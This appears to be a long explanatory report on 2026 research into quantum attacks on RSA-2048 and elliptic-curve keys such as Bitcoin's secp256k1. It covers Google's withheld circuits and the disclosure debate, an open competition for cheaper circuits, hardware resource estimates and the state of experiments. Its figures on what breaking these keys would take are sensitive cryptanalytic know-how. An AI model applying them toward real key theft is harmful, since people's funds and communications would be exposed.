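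One reason was that quantum circuits share many parts. The most resource-intensive operation in Google's circuits is a multiplication, and in a paper on a different algorithm the team had already published a way to do it with fewer qubits. Anyone who read that paper and noticed the connection could work out most of the secret, as Schrottenloher did. To protect the elliptic-curve circuits properly, Google would also have had to withhold research with no direct link to code-breaking.

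Gidney gave three more reasons why he expects such proofs to fail even when earlier papers don't give the secret away:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, so publicity could multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because researchers no longer have to wonder whether they are wasting their time.
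- The announcement identifies the people who know the secret, and someone could threaten them. This would be a serious danger if capable quantum computers already existed.

These arguments are mainly about whether secrecy works. Gidney did not dispute that details might help attackers more than defenders if a capable machine arrived soon. He takes an early arrival seriously but considers it unlikely. However, the secret would have had to last until such a machine existed, and it lasted two months. The delay gave defenders little extra time, and outside researchers had to rely on a proof that anyone with the right knowledge could have forged for part of that period.

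Trail of Bits also objected that a zero-knowledge proof can serve as a warning that a problem exists but doesn't replace full publication. In software security, a delay in disclosing a flaw normally ends with full publication, which helps defenders who need the details and researchers who want to build on them. The company did not take a position on whether Google had been right to withhold the circuits.

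Babbush and colleagues still have a reasonable case for publishing resource estimates without circuit designs, because someone planning a move to post-quantum cryptography needs to know the size of the machine, not how to arrange its gates. But the gate counts are credible today mainly because Schrottenloher published a design, and a future result that nobody could reproduce would leave planners with weaker evidence. Schrottenloher published in full so that others could reproduce his result, and his paper does not discuss the wider argument over disclosure.

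### Cheaper circuits

Google's proof soon attracted the kind of attention Gidney had described. On 30 May the blockchain company Eigen Labs used Google's public test program to launch ECDSA.Fail, an open competition to find circuits that need fewer resources to add points on secp256k1, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). More than 100 people took part, many using AI agents that proposed and tested changes. Google's secrecy only partly explains this interest, since the competition also depended on software that Google had chosen to release.

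Entrants tried to minimise a score, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the best score was 86% lower than that of the competition's starting circuit. The best circuit then used 1,151 qubits and 1.30 million gates, and its score was less than half that of Google's lower-gate circuit.

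The competition's task was easier than Google's. One of the two points was an ordinary known value, whereas in a real attack the quantum computer must choose that point from a table while in superposition. Long and colleagues built a version that can do this, with 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. It was correct on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. After allowing for the failures, its score is about a third lower than Google's, which is a fairer measure of the improvement than the "half" in the headlines. Long and colleagues caution that even this comparison is inexact, because the two projects count resources differently.

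Eli Ben-Sasson, chief executive of StarkWare, whose researchers took part in the competition, told The Block that every forecast of when a code-breaking machine would arrive now needed to be earlier. That conclusion goes well beyond the result. A more efficient circuit reduces the computation needed, but the competition included no estimates of physical qubits or error correction, and it did not make hardware easier to build.

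One later entry performed the step with 1,321 qubits and fewer than a million Toffoli gates. Another used only 813 qubits.

In a separate July paper, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of logical qubits needed for the complete attack on secp256k1 to 835, enough to hold three 256-bit numbers with 67 qubits to spare. Their circuit takes about 2 billion Toffoli gates, roughly 24 times as many as Google's smaller circuit. The design with the previous lowest qubit count, 1,098, required about 295 billion gates.

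A machine built for this circuit might not need fewer physical qubits than Google's, because the longer computation needs stronger error correction. Luo and colleagues estimate only the logical resources, so their paper does not show which machine would need fewer physical qubits.

In November, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, looked for a way to shorten each run of the computation. They started from a newer design by Häner and colleagues, which uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates in one run. Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 runs of 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates each, and an ordinary computer combines the results. Each run's qubit count multiplied by its gate count is 3.87 times smaller, so the machine can tolerate a higher rate of logical errors.

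Splitting shrinks the largest run, but all the runs together take almost nine times as much quantum work as three attempts with the original design. Guang and colleagues also proved that a run covering too little of the problem gives almost no information about the key, which limits how far the problem can be split. Within their limit on total work, splitting alone could shrink the largest run by a factor of only 1.86. The rest of their improvement came from more efficient arithmetic, including a circuit from ECDSA.Fail.

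### A machine-checked account of the attacks

A team in China used AI agents to translate much of the theory behind Shor's algorithm into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one theorem about RSA-2048 and another about P-256. Each states that a quantum algorithm can recover the secret with probability at least two thirds, using a stated number of logical qubits and gates.

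Lean checked every proof, but the final theorems assume some of the most important facts. The qubit and gate counts come from earlier papers. For P-256 they are 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates, from the 2017 paper by Roetteler and colleagues. For RSA-2048 they are 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion gates, which covers three runs of Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design. The researchers also assumed the success probabilities rather than deriving them from these circuits.

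The final theorems also rely on secret information. The RSA theorem's description of the problem includes the two secret prime factors, and the P-256 theorem's description includes the private key. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet built a complete computation that recovers the secret from a public key alone.

The supporting results are more substantial. For RSA, the team proved that its circuits for arithmetic with remainders give the right answers and clear their temporary data, a step the quantum computation needs to work. It also proved a lower bound on the chance of finding the repeating pattern that reveals the factors. For elliptic curves, it proved that a suitable measurement result determines the private key, and that the circuit for adding points works if the circuits inside it for division and other arithmetic work. The team has not yet connected a specific division circuit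 for P-256 to that proof.

The Lean work therefore checks parts of the mathematics behind both attacks, but not Google's or Schrottenloher's figures. Its gate count for P-256 is more than a thousand times Google's count for secp256k1 because it uses the much older circuit.

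## New hardware estimates from May to December 2026

Most hardware estimates published since March 2026 are for RSA-2048, for which Google gave no new figure. One estimate, from October, is that the attack would take about 23,000 "cat" qubits and three days. The RSA-2048 designs all run versions of Gidney's 2025 algorithm, so they differ mainly in their error-correcting codes and assumed hardware. For elliptic-curve keys, Babbush and colleagues kept their March figures in the journal version of their paper, and Oratomic gave no new totals for a complete attack in its July papers.

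### Half a million atoms in seven modules

In May 2026, two physicists from the universities of Illinois and Chicago published a design that spreads the attack on RSA-2048 over seven linked arrays of neutral atoms. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) describes six processor modules of 61,250 atoms each and a memory module of about 100,000, or roughly 470,000 atoms in all. The processors use surface codes of distance 25, and the memory uses the same high-rate code as Pinnacle. The design assumes that one operation in a thousand fails and that measuring an atom takes 1 millisecond.

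One run would take 190 days. The method needs about nine runs, so a single machine would take almost five years to break a key. Ten identical machines could do the runs in parallel in about 190 days, but they would need close to 5 million atoms in total. The paper's abstract gives the time only as 16% longer than on a single-module machine, which would need 164.5 days per run.

Xue and Covey expect later machines to need 100,000 qubits or fewer because they will use high-rate codes throughout. They chose a larger machine because they think these codes aren't ready for computing. They say nobody had yet demonstrated even the most basic operations on them. Decoding takes 30 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for a surface code, and the error checks require more complicated movements of atoms. These drawbacks matter less in a memory, which the machine seldom has to read.

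Oratomic's fast design for RSA-2048 needs about 102,000 atoms and 97 days, which is less than a quarter as many atoms as Xue and Covey's machine and much less time. Oratomic does not assume much better atoms, since both designs allow about a millisecond per round of error checking and neither total includes spare atoms to replace lost ones. Its advantage comes from computing in high-rate codes, performing many gates at once and using the 2019 factoring circuit. Xue and Covey's machine avoids the least tested parts of that plan.

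But it also depends on untested links between modules. The modules use up entangled pairs of qubits to pass information to one another. They must share 100,000 pairs per second, and Xue and Covey say existing links are many orders of magnitude short of the required speed and quality. As an alternative, they propose mounting some of the atom arrays on a fast-moving stage that sweeps them past the stationary arrays, so that atoms interact as they pass. A run would then take 297 days.

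Cutting the measurement time from 1 millisecond to 0.25 milliseconds would shorten a run on the six-processor machine only from 190 days to 130, because the processors would then spend more of their time waiting for the links. Xue and Covey also sketch a machine with about 950,000 atoms that would finish all its runs in 37 days. With established decoders, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

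### Separating memory from processing

The company Q-CTRL had published a different modular design in April, in *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues, 2026). The average qubit in Gidney's algorithm is idle 96% to 97% of the time, so the researchers divided the machine into small processors, a separate memory and specialised units for making magic states. They estimated that it could factor an RSA-2048 number with 381,000 physical qubits in 9.2 days. Adding a unit that only does addition raises the total to 439,000 qubits and cuts the time to 4.9 days.

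That second version uses about half as many qubits as Gidney's machine and takes about as long. Both run the same circuit of 1,399 logical qubits and link their qubits in a grid, so the saving doesn't come from a better algorithm or from long-range links within the modules. A third version assumes long-range links in the memory only and uses a high-rate code there, which lowers the total to 190,000 qubits while the time stays at 9.2 days. The "138x" in the title is a separate figure, the largest saving Mundada and colleagues found for one common subroutine compared with a conventional layout they chose as their baseline.

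They also dismiss Oratomic's attack on RSA-2048 as taking an unfeasible 120 years. That is fair for Oratomic's smallest machine, whose published range works out to roughly 30 to 300 years, but they leave out the version with 102,000 atoms.

In August, *Taming Spacetime Overhead and Design Complexity in Distributed Fault-Tolerant Superconducting Quantum Computation* (2026) applied Gidney's layout to linked superconducting chips. Unlike a single-chip estimate, it includes extra qubits at every interface and allows for errors and delays between chips. The calculation conservatively treats every link as active throughout each subroutine.

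### Dense codes on a chip with fixed wiring

In March, Google's researchers had passed over Pinnacle partly because its wiring requires ten connections per qubit. The original design was also impractical on a chip, where wiring is fixed, because its helper qubits attach to a block of data in a different place for each operation. Over a whole computation, a helper might need a link to any of the block's 510 data qubits.

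In September, Iceberg Quantum published a version for chips, *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Cohen, 2026). The helpers stay in place, and the machine instead moves the data around the block by swapping qubits that are already linked. This adds about four rounds of error checking to each logical operation. Each block also needs more helpers, and only half of its 16 logical qubits can take part in the computation, though the other half can still store data.

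With these changes, no qubit needs more than eight connections, and the machine would break RSA-2048 in a month with about 120,000 physical qubits. The February estimate was 98,000 qubits, assuming the same running time, algorithm, code, error rate (one in a thousand) and 1-microsecond cycle. Fixed wiring therefore needs a little over a fifth more qubits. The design addresses only part of Google's objection, because qubits still have up to eight connections, twice as many as on Google's flat chip, and some links still have to reach beyond neighbouring qubits.

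### Cat qubits

The smallest of the new estimates comes from the French company Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits. In late October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. Each run takes 7.84 hours, and the attack needs 9.6 runs on average.

A cat qubit stores information in a microwave field that can oscillate in either of two opposite phases. It uses combinations of the two, called cat states after Schrödinger's cat. A bit flip turns one oscillation into its opposite. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially less likely, while the rate of phase flips, the other kind of error, rises only in proportion to the number of photons.

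Because only phase flips are left to correct, the code can use a row of qubits instead of a grid. At distance 15, each logical qubit needs 15 data qubits, compared with 15 × 15 = 225 in a surface code.

Pappalardo and colleagues save more by using a chip with two facing layers. One layer holds the algorithm's data in a single block of a high-rate code designed for cat qubits. The other layer, made of simple rows, reads and writes the data and makes the magic states. Without the high-rate block, the machine would need 49,649 cat qubits and 2.67 days.

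The cat machine is fairly easy to compare with Gidney's 2025 machine, because both designs use about 1,400 logical qubits, a 1-microsecond cycle and a 10-microsecond reaction time. The cat machine is about 40 times smaller. Cat qubits in simple rows would alone make it about 18 times smaller, and the high-rate code roughly halves that size. The cat machine has less than a quarter as many qubits as Oratomic's fast RSA-2048 design and takes three days instead of 97. Much of the time saving comes from its assumed cycle, which is a thousand times shorter than for atoms.

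Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) gives the company's earlier estimates for the same key as roughly 350,000 cat qubits in 2023 and just under 100,000 in 2024. The company says that, to its knowledge, no published architecture is smaller at this running time. That is consistent with the other estimates here, but a cat qubit has to do more than an ordinary qubit, and nobody has yet built one that performs well enough.

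### The error rates behind the cat estimate

The main result assumes a phase-flip probability of 0.05% and no bit flips. Doubling the phase-flip probability to 0.1% raises the requirements only a little, to 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days.

The assumption about bit flips is much more demanding. One run uses 22,593 qubits for 7.84 hours, or about 20 years of operation in total across all the qubits, and one flip at the wrong moment can ruin the result. Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that each qubit would need a bit-flip time of about 100 years. Even then, failed runs would make the attack about 11% longer. They acknowledge that even a bit-flip time of two months would be far longer than any measured so far.

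If the bit-flip time were only about an hour, the machine would need another layer of error correction. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that this would double its size to about 45,000 cat qubits and that the attack would take at least as long. The machine would still have about a twentieth as many qubits as Gidney's, so the advantage of cat qubits doesn't depend entirely on century-long bit-flip times.

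The design can also trade qubits for time, although the figures are extrapolations. With 21,188 cat qubits, about 6% fewer, the attack would take eight days. With a total of 610,530 cat qubits spread over ten machines, it would take an hour and a quarter.

### Cat qubits against elliptic-curve keys

Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that an attack on secp256k1, the curve in Google's estimate, would take 29,588 cat qubits and 61.8 minutes. They reused the adders and table lookups from their RSA design without working out a layout for the elliptic-curve attack, and they regard both numbers as upper bounds.

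Google's machine would have up to 17 times as many qubits as the cat-qubit machine and finish about three times sooner, in 18 to 23 minutes. Little of this difference comes from the algorithm. The cat estimate uses about 58 million Toffoli gates, the same as the open circuit by Schrottenloher, a co-author of the estimate, and Google's lower-gate circuit uses about 64 million. The cat-qubit machine needs fewer qubits almost entirely because of its hardware and error-correcting codes.

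Oratomic's fastest machine for ECC-256 would use nearly the same number of qubits, about 26,000 atoms, but would take ten days. This comparison is less exact because Oratomic's estimate is for a different curve, P-256. The new figures are also a large improvement on the 2023 cat-qubit estimate of 126,133 qubits and nine hours.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller milestone, which is to break a 512-bit version of Diffie–Hellman, an older method for agreeing on a secret key. This would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already break keys of this size, but doing it on a quantum computer would show that the machine can run every part of the RSA-2048 attack together. Factoring a very small number wouldn't show this, because it doesn't need all of those parts.

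### Reading the new totals

The table gives the main version of each new estimate, with the March figures for the same kind of key.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Total time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratomic, March | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | neutral atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Mundada and colleagues, April | RSA-2048 | 381,000 | 9.2 days | separate processors and memory, grid links |
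| Xue and Covey, May | RSA-2048 | about 470,000 | almost 5 years | linked atom arrays, 1-millisecond measurement |
| Webster and colleagues, September | RSA-2048 | about 120,000 | 1 month | superconducting, eight fixed links per qubit |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
| Google, March | ECC-256 | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | superconducting, four fixed links per qubit |
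| Oratomic, March | ECC-256 | about 26,000 | 10 days | neutral atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | ECC-256 | 29,588 | about 1 hour | cat qubits, almost no bit flips |

Better algorithms could lower the RSA-2048 figures again, though not equally for every machine. In November, Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) modified Gidney's circuit so that a single table lookup serves several primes at once. With 1,461 logical qubits, the modified circuit uses 15% fewer Toffoli gates than the best version of Gidney's with the same number of qubits. With 1,806, it uses 46% fewer. Wide shared lookups save time on surface-code hardware, but they would slow down a small neutral-atom machine like Oratomic's.

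Each of these totals is a single figure that assumes the hardware meets its specification. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026), published in October, uses the range of error rates that experimenters have measured on superconducting qubits. The median requirement for RSA-2048 is then about 4.6 times the usual figure, and the top of the 90% range is about forty times the bottom. The range is wide because a surface code needs many more qubits as the error rate approaches its threshold, so an error rate modestly worse than specified can add more qubits than a better layout saves.

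## What the estimates assume and what machines could do in 2026

No quantum computer in 2026 came close to either design. Google's machine would run at about the speed the company's chips already reach, but it would need nearly 5,000 times as many qubits as its Willow chip has. Oratomic's smallest machine would need less than twice as many atoms as physicists have trapped in a single array, but nobody has computed with an array that large. The atomic machines that correct errors are slower and more error-prone than Oratomic assumes, and they have run for fewer than a hundred rounds of error checking.

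### Neutral atoms

| | Oratomic's designs for ECC-256 | Experiments by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms | about 10,000 to 26,000 | 448 in a working processor; 6,100 trapped without computing |
| Physical error rate | 0.07% to 0.093% | about 0.2% to 0.4% per two-qubit gate, not counting lost atoms |
| Time per round of checks | 1 millisecond | several milliseconds to about 200 milliseconds |
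| Rounds in one run | about 23 billion (balanced design) | up to 90 |
| Decoding | during the run | after the run, on recorded data |

Much of the evidence for Oratomic's approach comes from a Harvard-led experiment with up to 448 atoms, which the company's paper rounds to 500. In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025) stored a logical qubit in surface codes of distance 3 and distance 5 and ran four rounds of error checking on each. The larger, distance-5 code failed in 0.62% of rounds, 2.14 times less often than the distance-3 code, so the machine was below the error threshold. Dolev Bluvstein and Madelyn Cain worked on this experiment before Oratomic's launch.

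With an error rate of 0.62% per round, the logical qubit fails about once in 160 rounds. The memory in Oratomic's balanced design holds more than a thousand logical qubits and must fail no more than about once in 200 billion rounds. Larger codes could close that gap if physical errors were rare enough. Bluvstein and colleagues estimated that better calibration, better single-qubit operations and four times as much laser power for the gates could make physical errors three to five times rarer.

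The test also did not reuse the helper atoms that perform the checks in each round. The researchers brought in a fresh set every time and measured them all at the end, whereas a computation with billions of rounds would have to measure its helpers along the way and use them again. Bluvstein and colleagues did reuse atoms in other experiments on the same machine, some up to 27 layers deep and others with up to 96 logical qubits active at once. However, they kept only a selected share of those runs, and the circuits could continue only until spare atoms ran low.

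Larger arrays have done less computing. One kept more than 3,000 atoms in operation by continually loading new ones, but it performed only simple tests with single-qubit operations. The array of 6,100 atoms, from the laboratory of Oratomic's co-founder Manuel Endres, has not computed anything. Cain and colleagues also cite an optical device that creates 360,000 traps, though nobody had yet put atoms in them.

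### Continuous error correction

In June 2026 the company Atom Computing and its collaborators combined error correction with a steady supply of new atoms (*Quantum error correction with the toric code*). They measured some atoms during the run while protecting the others, replaced any that were lost, and refilled the store of spares every ten rounds. The toric code is a relative of the surface code that links qubits as if they lay on the surface of a doughnut, so a flat chip with links only between neighbours could not run it.

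The researchers compared a code using 32 atoms with one using 64. In runs of up to eight rounds, the larger code failed less often. After four rounds, the smaller code had failed about 1.3 times as often, averaged over the two kinds of error. The larger code's advantage nearly disappeared when they extended the runs to 90 rounds for the smaller code and 70 for the larger. Both codes then failed in about 0.63% of rounds for one kind of error, while for the other kind the smaller code failed in 3.4% and the larger in 3.0%.

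Reloading did not seem to be the cause. The researchers suspect that the atoms slowly heated up, which made them more likely to escape. They also warn against extrapolating from a few rounds and say they cannot rule out that error rates rise as the system grows.

In King (2026), *Quantum Error Correction with Toric Code*, the company's chief scientist calls this the first complete demonstration of error correction with neutral atoms and puts it on a par with Google's work. That is reasonable if it refers to the operations the machine combined. But error correction is useful only if larger codes make fewer errors, and King acknowledges that the long runs suggest the machine was operating near the threshold at which this begins to happen.

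A simpler test showed that stored information can outlast the atoms holding it. The researchers used a repetition code, which protects against only one of the two kinds of error, and added a half-second wait to each round. The information lasted 225 seconds on average, while individual atoms stayed in their traps for only 10 to 16 seconds.

### Errors, speed and decoding in atomic machines

Two-qubit gates were the largest source of error in Atom Computing's experiment. When both atoms survived, a gate failed 0.43% of the time, roughly five times the rate that Oratomic's designs need. In another 0.96% of gates, at least one atom was lost. A lost atom does less damage than an error whose location is unknown, because the machine can detect the loss and pass its location to the decoder. But the error model in the main text of Oratomic's paper includes only faulty operations, not lost atoms.

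Other atomic machines have better gates. *Sustaining high-fidelity quantum logic in neutral-atom circuits via mid-circuit operations* (2026) describes an experiment that kept gates about 99.8% accurate over five rounds, after correcting for lost atoms. The error rate of about 0.2% is still two to three times too high for an attack on ECC-256.

The gap in speed is wider. The Harvard-led machine took several milliseconds per round, and Atom Computing's took about 200 milliseconds with the larger code. Cain and colleagues note that the Harvard-led team had not optimised for speed. They expect their own codes to need only simple movements, but their machine would also be much larger. Slower rounds would lengthen every run and give the atoms more time to pick up errors while waiting.

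The machine must also decode its measurements, which means working out from them what errors occurred. An experiment that only stores information can do this afterwards, as both teams did. A computation usually cannot wait, because the machine has to interpret one measurement before it can finish a Toffoli gate. Bluvstein and colleagues' decoder took about a microsecond per run when a graphics processor handled many runs together, but that figure measures total output, not the delay before a single result. They said the method needed more work before it could handle larger systems.

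Oratomic's codes are much larger than those in either experiment. Xue and Covey give decoding times for high-rate codes that are far longer than Oratomic's one-millisecond round.

The review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) concludes that computing under error correction, rather than just storing a quantum state, still requires substantial work. It describes going from tens of logical qubits to thousands as an enormous challenge.

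### Superconducting chips

Larger codes have already made fewer errors on Google's chips, though on a small scale. In 2023 its researchers found that a logical qubit made from 49 physical qubits was slightly more reliable than one made from 17, according to Physics World's *quantum processor enters unprecedented territory for error correction*. The improvement was much clearer on the next chip, Willow. Google's team reported in *Nature* that each step up in code distance, from 3 to 5 to 7, roughly halved the failure rate. The largest code used 101 qubits and failed in about 0.14% of rounds.

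Willow takes 1.1 microseconds per round of error correction, close to the speed Google's estimate assumes. Its decoder took 63 microseconds on average with the distance-5 code, whereas the estimate allows the whole control system only 10 microseconds to react, with larger codes. The chip kept working with this decoder for up to a million rounds, or about a second, but Google's attack on ECC-256 would take more than a billion rounds.

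Later experiments have added operations without adding many qubits. In July 2026, *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reported gates between logical qubits on a 107-qubit chip, without discarding any runs. Each logical qubit had distance 3, so it could correct only one error at a time. In November, Google's researchers were still reporting experiments on up to 105 qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026).

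IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip shows why manufacturing matters as much as average quality. In *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026), researchers chose suitable patches of the chip and found that larger codes made fewer errors. But *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that a few poor qubits on the same chip greatly weakened this benefit, even though the average component was good enough. A larger code covers more of the chip, so it is more likely to include a bad part. Working around the defects allowed a distance-5 code to perform about as well as the best distance-3 code.

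Google's estimate assumes a single error rate for the whole machine. To meet that rate, builders would need hundreds of thousands of consistently good qubits, or a reliable way to work around bad ones, and they would have to control all the qubits at once. Andersen and Greplova, physicists at the Dutch research institute QuTech, therefore see scale as the main challenge for chips. For atoms, they see the main challenges as speed, stability and control.

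### Trapped ions

Some of the best error-correction results of 2026 came from trapped ions, which neither Google nor Oratomic used in its design. In October, Quantinuum reported that on its Helios machine, each step up in the size of a colour code, another relative of the surface code, cut logical errors about 12-fold on average. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) gives the lowest failure rate as 0.0005%. The 12-fold reduction is much larger than the roughly twofold reductions on Willow and the Harvard-led machine, so fewer qubits could provide the same protection. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies speed as the remaining constraint.

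In December, Rehman (2026) reported in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that graphics processors had decoded errors on Quantinuum's Helios machine during a fault-tolerant computation. This is closer to what an attack would require than decoding recorded data, though Helios is slower than a superconducting chip and so gives its decoder more time.

Ions have also provided a small test of the family of codes that Oratomic uses. In *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes*, Tham, Goldman and colleagues (2026) stored four logical qubits in 18 ions at the company IonQ. Some of the logical qubits lasted about as long as the ions' own quantum states, or slightly longer. Oratomic's memory would hold hundreds of times as many logical qubits, and they would have to be far more reliable than the atoms that store them.

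### Separate demonstrations and one machine

By the end of 2026, separate experiments had demonstrated arrays of thousands of trapped atoms, accurate gates, error correction below the threshold, and continuous reloading of atoms. A code-breaking machine would need all of these at once, and improving one can make another worse.

In Atom Computing's experiment, the machine regularly swapped the atoms that held data with helper atoms so that it could measure and cool every atom in turn. The swaps prevented errors from building up over ten rounds, but each atom then went through eight two-qubit gates between measurements instead of four, which made losses among the measured atoms more common. Each reload also slightly disturbed the stored qubits and raised the number of detected errors for about three rounds.

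Speed and accuracy conflict in a similar way. Moving atoms faster heats them, and gates are less accurate on hot atoms. Atom Computing's researchers hope that faster gates, less sensitive to temperature, will let them move the atoms faster without causing too many errors.

Larger arrays also make it harder to supply enough laser power. Accurate gates need intense light, and so far experimenters have achieved them only across regions of a few hundred atoms. Cain and colleagues note that present experiments use the laser only about 0.1% of the time, because each gate lasts about 200 nanoseconds and the pause between gates is at least 200 microseconds. They argue that sweeping the beam across different parts of the array during the pauses could let one laser serve up to a thousand times as many atoms. The idea is sensible, but they propose it as a future method, and the sweeping would have to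 preserve the accuracy of the gates.

### Why qubit counts mislead

Atom Computing has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits, but its error-correction experiment used at most 64 in a single code. The 6,100-atom array is about 58 times the size of Willow, but of the two, only Willow has performed error correction. A larger array helps only if the machine can control the additional qubits accurately. The survey *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) notes that the design of superconducting hardware increasingly depends on the needs of error correction as well as the number of qubits.

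Counting logical qubits instead does not solve the problem. In September, the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but it used a distance-2 code (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Such a code can detect an error but cannot identify which qubit to repair, so runs with errors are usually thrown away. This would not work for a long computation, because almost every run would contain an error.

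*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reported a calculation done in autumn with 70 error-corrected logical qubits. That is more than twice Infleqtion's number, but the count alone does not show how many operations the qubits could perform before failing.

The length of the computation matters too. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran algorithms on up to 12 logical qubits, according to Quantum.world, and their largest trial of one algorithm used 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The researchers did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant. Google's circuits for ECC-256 need 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates between logical qubits, each of which would take many physical operations. A useful measure of progress would therefore combine the number of logical qubits with their failure rate, speed and the number of gates they can perform.

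### Objections and replies

Jeff Thompson, the head of the rival company Logiqal, told Ostrovsky that many of Oratomic's assumptions are "untested". The experiments support him, since nobody has operated a block of thousands of atoms as an error-correcting code, performed surgery on one, or completed a round of checks in one millisecond on a machine of that size.

Thompson's other criticism is that it is easy to shrink the machine by assuming better qubits. This is less convincing as an explanation of Oratomic's result, because most of the reduction comes from denser codes. But he is right that the design depends on better qubits than anyone has yet demonstrated in a large atomic machine. Both he and Oratomic's researchers have a commercial interest in the comparison.

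Cain and colleagues reply in their paper that the separate capabilities "appear to be mutually compatible", but that integrating them would take substantial development. They also told Ostrovsky that "many open challenges" remain. Both sides therefore agree that the machine needs major engineering work, and they differ mainly over how much confidence the separate demonstrations justify. Atom Computing's result partly supports Oratomic because it shows that measurement, replacement and reloading can work together, but it also shows that performance can still fall well short when they are combined.

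Maria Violaris, an outside physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that Oratomic's smallest design relies mostly on capabilities that leading laboratories have shown separately, while the fast one needs future innovation. The smallest machine, however, would have to run continuously for years.

Andersen and Greplova are cautious about both Google's and Oratomic's estimates. The machines do not exist yet, and both approaches face "enormous engineering challenges". They expect further breakthroughs to reduce the number of qubits needed, and argue that better qubits and better connections matter as much as larger machines. They mention semiconductor qubits, which might combine some of the flexibility of atoms with the speed of chips. Their own institute recently moved such qubits around a chip without losing accuracy.

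### Company plans and funding

Investors have put large sums into atomic quantum computers since the March papers. Oratomic announced a $300 million funding round on 6 July 2026, co-led by ARCH Venture Partners, Spark Capital and Khosla Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Quantum startup Oratomic banks $300M to race straight to fault-tolerance* (2026). The company plans to use the money to build hardware, do research and hire physicists and engineers. It hopes to have a commercially useful machine before the end of the decade.

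The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Raises $300 Million Series A* lists Scott Aaronson and Infleqtion, which also builds atomic computers, among the investors. In April, Ostrovsky had described Aaronson as unaffiliated, but Aaronson's investment is relevant to his later comments on Oratomic.

In June, Atom Computing (2026) put its total funding at more than $300 million, including a planned $100 million from the US Department of Commerce, for which it had signed a letter of intent. QuEra is working with Amazon's cloud business on a fault-tolerant machine that it intends to launch in 2028, as Wheatley (2026) reported in June in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*.

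Google is also hedging by working on both kinds of hardware. On 24 March, a week before Google's paper on elliptic-curve keys, Neven (2026) announced in *Building superconducting and neutral atom quantum computers* that the company would add neutral atoms to its long-running work on superconducting chips. Google had already invested in QuEra in 2024, and a spokesperson told Ostrovsky that it had been assessing atomic computers for several years.

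These investments will pay for larger experiments, but they are not evidence that the machines will work. A fault-tolerant computer launched in 2028 could also be far too small to break a key, since the term describes how a machine handles errors, not how many logical qubits it has.

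## How forecasts and migration deadlines moved

In 2026 several companies and governments set dates between 2029 and 2031 for replacing the encryption on their most important systems. The usual target had been 2035. Forecasts of when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist also moved earlier, but it is hard to say how much the two March papers contributed, because the best-known survey of experts came out just before them.

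News reports often mix forecasts and deadlines with resource estimates. A forecast gives the chance that a code-breaking machine will exist by a certain date. A deadline is the date by which an organisation plans to have replaced its encryption, and a careful organisation sets it well before it expects the machine. A resource estimate, such as Google's figure of 500,000 qubits, describes the machine but doesn't predict when it will be built.

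Within a few paragraphs in TIME, Ostrovsky reported the new papers, a 39% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within a decade, and a 2035 deadline for preparing. An organisation can set a 2029 deadline without expecting such a machine that year, but readers can easily mistake a deadline of 2029 or 2035 for a prediction.

### The position before March 2026

The 39% figure almost certainly comes from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, a survey by the security company evolutionQ for the Global Risk Institute. Its 26 experts put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The midpoint of the ten-year range is 38.5%, which rounds to 39%.

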